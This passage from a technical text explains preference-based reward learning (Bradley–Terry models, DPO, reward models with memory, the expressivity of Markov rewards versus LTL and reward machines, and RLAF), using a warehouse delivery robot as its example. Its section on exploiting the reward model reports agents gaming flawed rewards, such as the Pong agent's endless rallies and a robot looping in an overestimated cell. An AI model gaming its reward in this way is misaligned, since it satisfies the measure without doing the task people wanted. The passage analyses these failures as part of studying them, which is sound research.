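Later methods get more out of each answer. Abdelkareem and colleagues describe one that updates the rewards of all the agent's stored experience whenever the reward model changes, so old runs remain useful for training. Another treats the reward model's most confident predictions as extra answers from the judge.

*STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used between 100 and 4,000 comparisons per task. With 100 comparisons, a simulated cheetah learned to run at 96 per cent of the best performance. Across six tasks, the agents averaged 94 per cent of the score of an agent trained on the true reward, compared with 70 per cent for the best earlier method tested.

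The judge in these six tasks was a program that always chose the segment with the higher true reward, so the drop from 700 comparisons to 100 does not show that human effort fell by the same amount. In a benchmark that Abdelkareem and colleagues review, two leading methods performed well only when the simulated judge made no errors. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) compared such programs with human judges and found that they often disagreed, partly because the programs missed context such as the direction a robot was heading.

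A trainer may also have old comparisons, perhaps from a judge who was careless or knew the task poorly. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) use such comparisons to form probability distributions over the reward function and the environment's transitions. In each new episode, their algorithm draws two samples from these distributions, computes the best policy for each, runs both policies and has a judge compare the results. The old comparisons help more if the algorithm is also given information about how competent the earlier judge was.

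### Direct preference optimisation

Developers of language models train on the same kind of feedback. A person compares two answers to the same prompt, and the policy is the language model itself. The standard method fits a reward model r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x and then maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the language model before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the new model's answer probabilities have moved from those of π_ref, and β sets the cost of moving. This cost keeps the policy close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate.

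Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The policy that maximises the objective above has a known form:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which is too expensive to compute. But the Bradley–Terry model only needs the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels. With y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the rejected one, the loss is

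−ln σ( β ln [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β ln [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

The program can minimise this directly over the language model's parameters, without fitting a reward model or sampling new answers. At the start π equals π_ref, so the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with β = 0.1 the predicted preference rises only to 0.53 and the loss falls to 0.63. To reach 0.82, as in the robot example, the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's must grow about three-million-fold. Small changes to each word's probability can achieve this, because an answer's probability is a product over all its words. For two answers of 100 words each, training would need to raise each word's probability by only 8 per cent in the preferred answer and lower it by 7 per cent in the rejected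 one.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to six billion parameters. It controlled the sentiment of generated text better than the standard method and did as well or better on summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

In this form, DPO suits text generation better than warehouse robotics. Z(x) cancels only if both options start from the same situation, but segments cut from a robot's runs usually start in different places. The formula for the best policy also assumes that the policy alone determines the output, but a robot's trajectory also depends on physical effects such as wheel slip.

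### Package then dock, or dock then package

The robot's reward model r̂(s, a) receives one cell and one action at a time, whereas a language model receives the whole text so far. Suppose the package is one cell west of the starting point and the dock is one cell east. In the first run, the robot drives west to the package, back to the start, east to the dock and back to the start. In the second run, it makes the same round trips in the opposite order, so it reaches the dock without the package.

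Both runs contain the same four steps: west from the start, east from the package cell, east from the start and west from the dock. Their summed rewards are equal whatever r̂ is, so the predicted probability is always 0.5. Even if a person prefers the first run every time, the loss stays at 0.69 per comparison, and more comparisons do not help.

If the recordings stop as soon as the robot has visited both places, the sums can differ, because the first run leaves out the move west from the dock and the second leaves out the move east from the package cell. However, a reward function that gives a point for each move east out of the package cell would then fit the comparison. A robot trained on it would move in and out of that cell repeatedly and never visit the dock.

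### Reward models with memory

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, add a hidden state h to the reward model. After each step, a learned function δ computes the new hidden state from the old one and the latest state and action:

hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

The reward for that step is R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁). This resembles a reward machine, with h as the state and δ as the transition function. But h is a list of real numbers, and the program learns δ from data with an LSTM, a neural network that carries information forward through a sequence, so nobody has to choose propositions.

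In one of Early and colleagues' test tasks, which is almost the delivery task, an agent has to enter a key zone before a treasure zone, and the state contains only its position. They knew in advance that two numbers could store the relevant history in their tasks, so they used a hidden state of that size. They also gave the hidden state to the agent, just as the product process gives it the automaton's state. Their agents matched or exceeded agents with access to the true rewards and hidden information. But the training data were program-generated numerical scores for whole trajectories, which carry more information than comparisons.

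Kim and colleagues trained reward models with memory on comparisons they made themselves. Their Preference Transformer uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to compute a reward for each step from all the steps up to it. It also computes a weight for each step from the whole segment, so a fall or a crucial turn can count for more than an uneventful second. The weighted sum of rewards replaces R in the Bradley–Terry formula. They compared their model with a memoryless one and an LSTM, using the same policy-learning algorithm for all three. The table shows average scores for mazes and locomotion tasks, and success rates in per cent for robot-arm tasks.

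| Reward used for training | Mazes | Locomotion | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own reward | 58.79 | 84.37 | 78.56 |
| Memoryless reward model | 20.16 | 62.43 | 72.81 |
| LSTM | 24.29 | 70.98 | 68.69 |
| Preference Transformer | 49.35 | 83.72 | 74.66 |

The gain in the mazes is large, but memory probably does not explain it. The LSTM also has memory, and it scored little better than the memoryless model. Bai and colleagues later reached 58.67 in the same mazes with the same human comparisons, and the reward model they describe takes one state and action at a time. They changed the loss and the policy training instead.

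A double backflip is a better test, because the reward has to depend on how many times the robot has turned. Kim and colleagues taught it to the one-legged robot with 300 comparisons, while an agent with a memoryless reward model failed to learn it. But the policies in their main experiments had no memory. Such a policy can work if the state includes speeds and joint angles, but the delivery robot's policy would still need information about whether the robot has the package.

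### Exploiting the reward model

Even a reward model with memory is only an estimate, and training searches for the behaviour that the model scores highest. Suppose the model's errors in the 100 cells of the warehouse are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest overestimate will typically be about 0.25. At γ = 0.9, the robot can gain 2.5 points of estimated return from this error alone by staying in that cell forever.

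When Christiano and colleagues trained an agent to play Pong using only comparisons collected at the start of training, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless rallies. The early comparisons had captured only part of the true reward. Asking the judge for comparisons throughout training helps because the judge sees the new behaviour and can prefer an alternative, but this corrects bad behaviour only after it has occurred.

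The loss encourages overconfidence when comparisons are scarce. If the person prefers segment 1, the loss keeps falling as R₁ − R₂ grows, so the best fit to a single comparison is an infinite difference. Assuming that people sometimes answer at random limits how much a mistaken answer can add to the loss, but the loss still falls as the difference grows. Bai and colleagues replace the target probabilities of 1 and 0 with 1 − ε and ε, which makes the best difference ln((1 − ε)/ε), or about 2.2 for ε = 0.1. They also compute a cautious estimate of future returns, using only actions that the agent has tried, and penalise the policy for moving away from the actions this estimate favours.

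Jia trains language models more pessimistically, through a game between the policy and a reward model that must stay within a range consistent with the collected preferences. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its policy defines an implicit one, and Rafailov and colleagues left open how over-optimisation would appear in DPO.

Reward models are also hard to evaluate. The usual test is to train a policy on the reward model and measure the policy's performance. Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, point out that unstable training can make a good reward model look bad, and that an agent can make a flawed one look good by exploiting it. They instead construct a series of progressively better policies, from the rejected behaviour to the preferred behaviour, and check whether the reward model ranks them in that order.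 Their method assumes that all the preferred trajectories come from one optimal policy and all the rejected ones from another, but in Christiano and colleagues' loop the same half-trained policy may have produced both.

### Behaviour that nobody compared

If no segment shown to the judge includes a wet cell, the comparisons do not constrain the reward there, and the robot's behaviour near water depends on how the neural network extrapolates. Rare behaviour is easy to miss, because a policy that enters the water once in a hundred runs has a 37 per cent chance of staying dry in all of the next hundred.

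Some algorithms do have guarantees, but only for average performance. Agnihotri and colleagues bound the regret, which is the expected difference in reward between the best policy and the one their algorithm returns. In a warehouse task with 200 states (counting each cell with and without the package), four actions and ten-step episodes with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the regret cannot exceed 10. Even if the old comparisons already give a near-optimal policy with probability 0.9, their general bound falls below 10, at 85 per cent confidence, only after about 1.5 million new comparisons. Such worst-case bounds are usually very loose, and the algorithm outperformed its competitors in their experiments, but the bound gives a warehouse owner little practical assurance.

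A more modest goal is to avoid making a policy worse. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) let the user choose a minimum performance and a risk δ, and their algorithm returns a policy below that minimum with probability at most δ. They did not learn the reward from comparisons. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) addresses the case where the reward is unknown, and defines the problem as finding a lower bound on a policy's performance that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

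Tse, Thomas and Niekum (2025) present POSTPI, an algorithm that learns from a set of comparisons, in *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback*. The user supplies an initial policy and δ, and the probability that POSTPI returns a policy worse than the initial one under the true, unobserved reward is guaranteed to be at most δ. They report that it reliably met this guarantee in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks. The guarantee does not ensure improvement, since an algorithm that always returned the initial policy would also satisfy it.

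"Not worse" also refers to overall performance. Suppose the judge's true reward is 10 for a delivery, minus 5 for entering the water and minus 0.1 per step. An initial policy that always delivers dry in 20 steps earns 8. A new policy that delivers in 10 steps but enters the water in one run out of ten earns 8.5 on average, so it counts as an improvement even though it enters the water more often. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) gives language models a high-confidence guarantee for safety itself, but the guarantee holds only if the confidence bounds are valid and the prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in the data.

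## What formulas, rewards and orderings can each express

Training can fail because the objective cannot represent the task, and unlike a shortage of data, this problem would remain even with unlimited data. For example, a reward model that scores one cell and one action at a time cannot learn to rank "package, then dock" above "dock, then package", however many comparisons it is trained on. Researchers find such limits by comparing the rankings of policies that each kind of objective can produce, without considering learning.

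### Objectives as rankings of policies

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective. It treats the environment (states, actions, transition probabilities and a distribution over starting states) as given, and the objective as a ranking of all the policies in it. The ranking is a total preorder, which means that any two policies can be compared and ties are allowed. Formalism X can express formalism Y if, in every environment, X can produce every ranking that Y can. A single counterexample in a small environment is therefore enough to show that X cannot express Y.

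Whole rankings of policies are useful because training often fails to find the best policy. An objective that puts the right policy on top but ranks the others badly guides a half-trained robot poorly.

Five of the 17 formalisms matter most for formulas and preferences:

| Formalism | What the designer supplies | What ranks the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | A number for each move and a discount factor | Expected discounted return |
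| Reward machine | A finite automaton that outputs rewards, and a discount factor | Expected discounted return |
| LTL | A formula | Probability of satisfying the formula |
| Trajectory function | A number for each whole trajectory | Expected number |
| Policy ordering | The ranking itself | The ranking itself |

Reward machines can express every Markov reward, because a machine with a single state can output the same reward function throughout. Neither LTL nor reward machines can express everything the other can, but trajectory functions can express both, because a reward machine's discounted return and an LTL formula's verdict of 1 or 0 are both numbers assigned to a whole trajectory. Policy orderings can express everything by definition, but writing one down means ranking infinitely many policies by hand. Subramani and colleagues conclude that no formalism is both the most expressive and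 easy to optimise with current methods.

Reward machines are also limited by their finite memory. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a machine can distinguish histories only by patterns that regular expressions can describe, so it cannot count without limit. It can give a bonus for every tenth delivery, but if the robot works forever, the machine cannot make the reward for each delivery equal to the number of deliveries so far.

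### Where formulas and reward machines differ

At every step, a parked robot can stay silent, beep or sound a siren, and nothing else changes. Its owner prefers permanent silence to permanent beeping, and permanent beeping to a permanent siren. A Markov reward of 1, 0 and −1 for the three actions produces this ranking, but no LTL formula can. Each of the three policies produces exactly one trajectory, and a formula is either true or false on it. A formula can therefore sort the policies into at most two levels, and the owner's ranking has three.

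This limit is weaker when outcomes are random. If three policies satisfy the delivery formula with probabilities 1, 0.7 and 0, we can rank all three by those probabilities. But all policies that succeed every time still tie.

In the other direction, Subramani and colleagues use a task that never ends. Suppose the robot waits beside the wet patch, and at each step it drives in with probability α and gets stuck. If α is 0, it satisfies "never on wet floor" with probability 1. If α is above 0, even 0.001, it will certainly drive in eventually, so it satisfies the formula with probability 0. The formula therefore ranks α = 0 first and ties all other values of α.

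A reward machine cannot reproduce this ranking. Discounting makes distant rewards negligible, so the return approaches its value at α = 0 as α shrinks. If all policies with α above 0 had the same return, the policy with α = 0 would therefore have that return too. For example, with a reward of 1 for every step that begins on dry floor and γ = 0.99, the return is 100 for α = 0, about 91 for α = 0.001 and about 2 for α = 0.5.

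Most owners would probably prefer the reward's ranking here, since a robot that typically stays dry for a thousand steps is more useful than one that stays dry for two. The difference disappears if the task has a fixed length, because a reward machine that gives reward only at the end then ranks policies by their probability of staying dry.

The comparison covers only policies that choose actions based on the environment's current state alone. This excludes policies trained on the product process, which also use the automaton's state. According to Subramani and colleagues, every proof that one formalism cannot express another also holds for policies with memory, but some of the proofs that one formalism can express another do not.

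### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Suppose the robot shuttles between the two ends of a corridor with two lanes, starting at either end with equal probability. Staff don't care which lane it uses, as long as it uses the same one in both directions so that the other stays free. The state records only which end the robot is at. If r(E, 1) is the reward for leaving the east end in lane 1, and so on, the four deterministic policies have these values, up to a common factor:

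- Lane 1 both ways: r(E, 1) + r(W, 1)
- Lane 2 both ways: r(E, 2) + r(W, 2)
- Lane 1 from the east, lane 2 from the west: r(E, 1) + r(W, 2)
- Lane 2 from the east, lane 1 from the west: r(E, 2) + r(W, 1)

The two good policies together contain the same four rewards as the two bad ones, so their values have the same total, and each good policy cannot be worth more than each bad one. A reward machine can express the task by storing the last lane and giving a reward of 1 whenever the robot uses it again. The LTL formula G((lane1 → X lane1) ∧ (lane2 → X lane2)), where → means "implies", also expresses it by requiring the robot to keep using the same lane.

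This is a version of an example by Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They consider three ways a designer might define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial order on policies, or a partial order on trajectories of a fixed length. For each, they prove that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. This is still true of some tasks when the designer can also choose the discount factor.

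The delivery task is an example with trajectories. As before, the package is one cell west of the start and the dock is one cell east. Let x be the discounted reward for a round trip to the package and y for a round trip to the dock, each two steps long. A four-step run to the package and then the dock has return x + γ²y. For this to exceed the return of the reverse order, y + γ²x, the package trip must be worth more than the dock trip. But it should also exceed the return of two trips to the package, x + γ²x, which requires the dock trip to be worth more. These requirements contradict each other even though discounting makes the reward depend on when each trip happens.

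Skalse and Abate, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), show that a Markov reward can make a set of policies the optimal ones if and only if the set contains all policies that choose only allowed actions, for some set of allowed actions in each state. If both lanes are allowed at both ends, mixing them is also optimal. It follows that no Markov reward makes a random policy the only optimal one. A security robot that should choose its patrol route at random, so that a thief cannot predict it, needs a different kind of objective.

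A designer can find out whether a suitable reward exists. Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that does this in polynomial time, which means that the computing time grows manageably with the size of the problem. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

1. The program calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state on average, with later visits discounted. It does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action.
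2. A policy's value is the sum of these visit frequencies multiplied by the unknown rewards. The program can therefore write "all acceptable policies tie" and "each beats its neighbours by at least ε" as linear constraints on the rewards.
3. A linear program finds the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is positive, the program returns the rewards. Otherwise, no Markov reward expresses the task.

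They ran this algorithm on random tasks in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and sampled 200 tasks for each setting. In nearly all settings, some tasks had no suitable reward, and the share of tasks that had one fell as the acceptable policies became more different from each other. Random tasks may not resemble tasks people care about, but the lane example suggests that ordinary requests can also lack a suitable reward.

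Rewards can express more tasks if acceptable policies only have to beat unacceptable ones, rather than also tie for best. Suppose the only unacceptable policy is to use lane 2 both ways. Any reward that makes the other three policies tie for best makes this one tie with them. But a reward of 1 for lane 1 and 0 for lane 2 gives all three a higher return than the unacceptable policy.

The algorithm needs the transition probabilities, which the robot usually has to learn. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. A formula over labels can stay the same in every building, although the policy that best satisfies it may differ.

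Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that using several rewards at once can characterise any set of deterministic policies. A policy is acceptable if its return on each reward reaches a given minimum. In the corridor, one reward could give a point for taking lane 1 from the east and a point for taking lane 2 from the west. The good policies then average half a point per step, and the bad ones average 1 or 0. A second reward, equal to the negative of the first, lets the designer require an average of exactly one half, because a minimum on the second reward is a maximum on the first. But a robot that picks a lane at random each time also averages one half, so these particular limits work only for deterministic policies.

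### When a reward is enough

These counterexamples bear on the reward hypothesis, formulated by Richard Sutton in 2004, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. Its defenders can appeal to a theorem about choice under risk that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. A policy in an uncertain environment amounts to a lottery over trajectories. If there are finitely many possible trajectories, the theorem gives conditions under which the owner's preferences between lotteries match the expected value of some trajectory function:

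- The owner's preferences form a total preorder over all lotteries.
- Continuity: if the owner prefers A to B and B to C, then some lottery between A and C is better than B, and another is worse than B.
- Independence: if the owner prefers A to B, mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion does not change this.

A trajectory function need not be a sum of rewards for single moves. Bowling, Martin and colleagues, in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), as well as Pitis and Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, therefore added further axioms from which a Markov reward follows. The mathematics shows what any such axioms must rule out. If a move t earns r and has discount factor γ, then t followed by a continuation A is worth r + γV(A), so

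V(t, A) − V(t, B) = γ(V(A) − V(B))

Under a reward function, a shared beginning can shrink the difference between two continuations but cannot reverse their order. In the delivery task, the preferred order does reverse if the state is only the robot's cell, because a package trip is better at the start but a dock trip is better after one package trip. Adding "package held" to the state removes the conflict because the two choices no longer start from the same state.

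Subramani and colleagues point out that all three sets of axioms lead to a discount factor that can vary between transitions. Standard reinforcement learning keeps this factor constant, so the theorems support a broader version of the hypothesis than the usual algorithms implement.

The axioms also rule out some counterexamples. In one by Abel and colleagues, an acceptable and an unacceptable policy differ only in what they do in a state that neither ever reaches, so no reward can separate them. Bowling and colleagues interpret a preference between policies as a preference between the distributions of outcomes they produce. Under this interpretation, the two policies must rank equally, so accepting only one of them is not a legitimate goal. This argument does not rule out the lane task, whose policies behave in observably different ways.

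A stronger objection is that reasonable people may violate the axioms. Suppose a warehouse owner is satisfied with any policy that delivers with probability at least 0.95 and sees no benefit in a higher probability. If delivery is worth D and failure F, valuing a 0.95 chance of delivery as much as certain delivery requires 0.95D + 0.05F = D, so F = D, and the owner would have to be indifferent between delivery and failure. The owner's threshold preference therefore violates independence, and no trajectory function can express it.

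Such thresholds often concern a count, such as a bonus for at least 95 deliveries in 100 attempts. If one trajectory covers all 100 attempts, a trajectory function or a reward machine that counts to 100 can express the bonus exactly. The objection applies only if the owner cares about the probability itself.

Another owner might rank policies by the probability of staying dry and use the probability of delivery only to break ties. This violates continuity, since no chance of a delivery compensates for even a tiny risk of water. If the robot can vary both probabilities continuously, the ranking also can't be represented by giving each policy a single score. Each probability of staying dry would need its own range of scores to rank policies by delivery, and these ranges could not overlap. Each range would therefore contain a different rational number, but there are uncountably many probabilities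 of staying dry and only countably many rational numbers.

With a finite list of policies, a large enough weight on staying dry produces the same ranking, so the proof matters less than the preference it assumes. An owner with this preference would leave the robot parked if driving carried even a one-in-a-billion risk of water and parking carried none. Continuity probably describes most owners better, since by "never" they probably mean that they would accept only a very small risk of water, and only for a large enough benefit.

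### What an order leaves open

Even if the owner satisfies all the axioms, a ranking of trajectories does not generally determine the objective fully, though a ranking with two levels does. If satisfying the formula is worth a and violating it is worth b, with a greater than b, a policy that succeeds with probability p has expected value b + (a − b)p. This value increases with p, so every such choice of a and b ranks policies by their probability of satisfying the formula.

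Now suppose an automaton distinguishes three outcomes: violation, package only and delivery. Let violation be worth 0, delivery 1 and package only x, where x can be anything between 0 and 1. The score comes at the end of a run of fixed length, so discounting cannot affect the ranking. Three policies then compare as follows:

| Policy | Value | x = 0.5 | x = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers with probability 0.6, otherwise violates | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
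| Always ends with package only | x | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Delivers with probability 0.6, otherwise package only | 0.6 + 0.4x | 0.80 | 0.88 |

The risky policy is better than the guaranteed "package only" outcome when x is 0.5 and worse when x is 0.7. Both values are consistent with the order of the outcomes, so an automaton that supplies only the order cannot determine which policy is better. Each additional level adds another number that the order does not determine.

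Some choices don't depend on x. A policy's expected value can also be written as

x · P(package only or better) + (1 − x) · P(delivery)

If one policy is at least as good as another on both probabilities and better on one, it ranks higher for every x between 0 and 1. The last policy in the table beats the other two in this way. But training often has to trade one probability against the other, and then the value of x determines the robot's behaviour, whether or not the designer chose that value deliberately.

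### What noisy answers add

Comparisons from people can provide these missing numbers because people are inconsistent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability P of preferring one run to another determines the difference in reward:

difference = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose that in 90 per cent of comparisons people prefer delivery to package only, and in 75 per cent they prefer package only to violation. The differences are 2.20 and 1.10. Rescaling so that violation is worth 0 and delivery 1 gives package only a value of x = 1.10 / 3.30, or one third, so the risky policy wins. The model also predicts that people will prefer delivery to violation 96 per cent of the time, which the trainer can check.

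An automaton that always answers correctly ranks delivery above package only, and package only above violation, in every comparison. As with any unanimous answers, the best-fitting differences are then infinite, and the loss can approach zero for any x between 0 and 1. The reward model's x depends on how often each pair appears in the data, on the network and on when training stops. Bai and colleagues' smoothed targets would make the differences finite but would not recover the owner's values. If the data contain only neighbouring outcomes and the targets are 0.9 and 0.1, both differences become 2.2 and x becomes 0.5 for every owner.

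The errors indicate the size of a difference in reward only under the model's assumption that people make fewer errors when the difference is larger. If people chose correctly 95 per cent of the time for every pair, their errors would not indicate its size. The size is also hard to estimate when answers are nearly unanimous. An increase from 99 to 99.9 per cent raises the difference from 4.6 to 6.9, but a trainer would need thousands of comparisons to tell these rates apart.

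Even accurately estimated differences need not match the owner's attitude to risk. Suppose people almost always recognise a delivery and choose it over package only in 99 per cent of comparisons, but often overlook a wet wheel and choose package only over violation in just 75 per cent. This gives x = 1.10 / 5.69, or about 0.19, so the robot would accept any gamble with more than a 19 per cent chance of delivery, even if it would otherwise end up in the water. An owner whose stock would be ruined by water might want a chance of at least 90 per cent. The Bradley–Terry difference measures how reliably people tell two outcomes apart, which depends on how visible the difference is as well as how much it matters.

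In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, x comes from choices between gambles. The trainer would ask the owner to choose between a guaranteed "package only" and a policy that delivers with probability q and otherwise violates the rule. The trainer would then vary q until the owner had no preference, and x is the value of q at that point. Christiano and colleagues' judges compared recorded segments instead, and a recording of a successful delivery may show little about how likely the robot was to end up in the water.

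## Using an automaton to rank trajectories

People take time to compare trajectories, and they make mistakes. If someone has written an automaton for the task, a program can run it on two recorded trajectories and label the one that made more progress as preferred. Alinejad, Velasquez, Wang and Atia proposed this in October 2025 under the name reinforcement learning from automaton feedback (RLAF). They offer it as an alternative to writing rewards by hand for tasks that depend on history.

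### From automaton to policy

For the delivery robot, RLAF works as follows:

1. The robot makes a number of runs, and the program records the cell, the action and the automaton's state at every step.
2. The program scores each run by its progress on the task and compares the runs in pairs. The run with the higher score wins, and equal scores count as a tie.
3. The program fits a reward model r̂((s, u), a) to the comparisons, where s is the robot's cell and u is the automaton's state.
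4. A standard algorithm trains a policy on the product process with r̂ as the reward. RLAF's developers used Q-learning in discrete environments and TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions, in continuous ones.

The static variant goes through the steps once, with the robot moving at random in step 1. If none of the random runs reaches the package, every comparison concerns the distance to the package, and the reward model has no data about driving with the package. The dynamic variant repeats the steps with runs from the latest policy until performance is stable, so later comparisons can cover later stages of the task.

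The reward model also receives the automaton's state, so it can rank "package, then dock" above "dock, then package", which a reward model of the form r̂(s, a) could not do. Driving east from the start with the package is now a different input from driving east without it.

### Counting subgoals and distance

RLAF has two ways to score a run. The simpler one uses a list of subgoals:

score(τ) = w_s · N_s(τ) − w_d · d(τ)

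N_s is the number of subgoals that the run completed in order, and d is the distance from the robot's last position to the next subgoal. On a grid, this is the number of horizontal and vertical moves between the two cells, ignoring obstacles. The weights w_s and w_d are the designer's choice. With the package and the dock as subgoals and weights of 10 and 0.1, four runs score as follows:

| How the run ends | Subgoals | Distance | Score |
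|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 2 | 0 | 20.0 |
| Package held, 2 cells from the dock | 1 | 2 | 9.8 |
| Package held, 6 cells from the dock | 1 | 6 | 9.4 |
| No package, 1 cell from it | 0 | 1 | −0.1 |

A pass-or-fail reward would treat the last three runs as equal failures.

The program then fits the reward model with a margin ranking loss. For a preferred run τ_p and a rejected run τ_n, the loss is

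max(0, m − (R̂(τ_p) − R̂(τ_n)))

where R̂ is the discounted sum of the predicted rewards and m is a margin that the designer sets. Suppose m is 1 and the current model gives a return of 1.2 to the run that ended 2 cells from the dock and 0.9 to the one that ended 6 cells away. The difference is 0.3, so the loss is 0.7. If the model had the two returns the wrong way round, the loss would be 1.3.

Once the difference reaches 1, the loss is zero and the pair no longer affects the fit. The Bradley–Terry loss, by contrast, keeps pushing the rewards apart without limit when all the answers agree. But the margin is the same for every pair, so the loss uses only the order of the scores. The scores 9.8 and 9.4 differ by 0.4, and 9.8 and −0.1 differ by 9.9, but the required difference in reward is at least 1 in both cases.

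### A run through the water

Suppose the robot collects the package and then drives onto wet floor 3 cells from the dock. The automaton moves to "violated" and can never accept. But the robot has completed one subgoal, so the run scores 10 − 0.3 = 9.7. This ranks it above a run in which the robot kept the package dry but stopped 6 cells from the dock. If the recording continued and the robot drove on to the dock, the distance would fall to 0 and the score would rise to 10, above every run in which the robot kept the package dry but didn't deliver it.

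A dry delivery still scores 20, so the comparisons never rank a trajectory that enters the water above a successful dry one. The problem arises earlier in training, before the robot has found the dry route, because the comparisons then rank crossing the water above waiting without crossing it.

A designer could prevent this by ranking every run that ends in "violated" below all the others. Such runs are easy to identify from the automaton, since no path leads from that state to "delivered". RLAF's scoring algorithm does not include this rule, and the need for it would not show up in its test tasks, because they involve completing subgoals in the right order and have no event that the robot must always avoid.

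The list of subgoals can also conflict with the automaton. In one test task, the agent has to collect wood and iron in either order and then go to a factory. An automaton can represent both orders, but the scoring algorithm measures the distance to item N_s + 1 on a fixed list. If the list is wood, iron, factory and the agent collects the iron first, either the iron does not count yet, or it counts as one subgoal and the algorithm measures the distance to the iron that the agent already has. RLAF's developers acknowledge that their simple scores may not be enough for interleaved goals.

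### Borrowing values from a teacher

The second score comes from an agent that has already learned the same task in a simpler environment. *Automaton Distillation* (Singireddy, Nwaorgu and colleagues, 2023) presents the underlying technique, and a journal version appeared later (Nwaorgu, Singireddy and colleagues, 2026).

Their program first trains a teacher by Q-learning on the product process. It then groups the moves in the teacher's stored experience by the automaton's state and the label of the cell that the robot entered, and averages the teacher's Q-values within each group. The resulting short table doesn't refer to specific cells, so it can be used on a floor with a different layout, or even by a robot that moves continuously, as long as the task and the propositions are the same.

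Suppose the teacher's warehouse is a corridor with the package two moves from the start and the dock two moves beyond it. The reward is 1 for delivery and γ is 0.9. If the stored runs are all perfect deliveries, the table looks like this:

| Automaton state | Label of the next cell | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing done | ∅ | 0.73 |
| Nothing done | {p} | 0.81 |
| Package held | ∅ | 0.90 |
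| Package held | {d} | 1.00 |

Singireddy and colleagues use the table to speed up a second agent, the student. They replace the usual Q-learning target, r + γ · max Q, with

β · (teacher's average) + (1 − β) · (r + γ · max Q)

where β = 0.999ⁿ and n counts how often the student's training has sampled that automaton transition. The teacher's weight β falls to one half after 693 samples and to less than 1 per cent after 5,000. At first, the table tells the student that entering the package cell is worth 0.81 and any other move without the package 0.73. It offers no directions to the package, but once the student's own estimates take over, they spread the higher value back to neighbouring cells. Singireddy and colleagues prove that the tabular version converges to the optimal values if β tends to zero and the usual conditions for Q-learning hold. A misleading teacher can therefore slow the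 student down but cannot change what it eventually learns.

RLAF uses the same table to rank runs, scoring each run by the sum of the table's values over all its moves. For runs of equal length, this rewards early progress. In a ten-move run where the robot picks up the package but makes no further progress, it scores 8.7 if the pickup is on the second move and 7.7 if it is on the eighth. The score also handles water better than the subgoal count, provided the teacher has encountered wet floor, because a move that ends the task in failure has a Q-value near 0.

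However, a plain sum can misrank runs of different lengths. A perfect four-move delivery scores 0.73 + 0.81 + 0.90 + 1.00 = 3.44, and then the episode ends. A robot that picks up the package and circles with it until move 20 scores 17.7. From these comparisons, the robot would learn to keep the package. A designer could avoid this by counting only the moves that change the automaton's state, or by having the teacher subtract a large enough penalty for each step.

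The sum also gives the same value to every move that carries the package but does not reach the dock, whatever its direction. RLAF therefore suggests a combined score that adds the subgoal count and the distance, with a third weight for the table.

### How much the designer still decides

The subgoal score partly supports the claim by RLAF's developers that their method eliminates manual reward engineering. Only the ratio of the two weights can affect the comparisons, and it usually doesn't. On a 10 × 10 floor, a robot with the package is at most 18 cells from the dock, and a robot without it is at least 1 cell from the package. Any ratio above 17 therefore ranks all runs with the package above all runs without it. Weights of 10 and 0.1 give the same comparisons as weights of 1,000 and 0.1, so the designer does not have to tune them as they would a hand-written penalty.

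But the designer can still get the weights wrong. With weights of 1 and 0.1, a robot that holds the package 14 cells from the dock scores −0.4, while one that stands next to the package without picking it up scores −0.1. The comparisons would then teach the robot to leave the package alone. The designer also chooses the subgoals, the margin and the distance measure. A robot loses points when it has to drive away from the dock to get around a shelf. Adalat and Belardinelli found the same problem with distance-based rewards in gridworlds.

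Using a teacher still requires somebody to write a reward, because the teacher learns by standard reinforcement learning. The student's designer no longer has to write one, but any mistake in the teacher's reward will affect the table.

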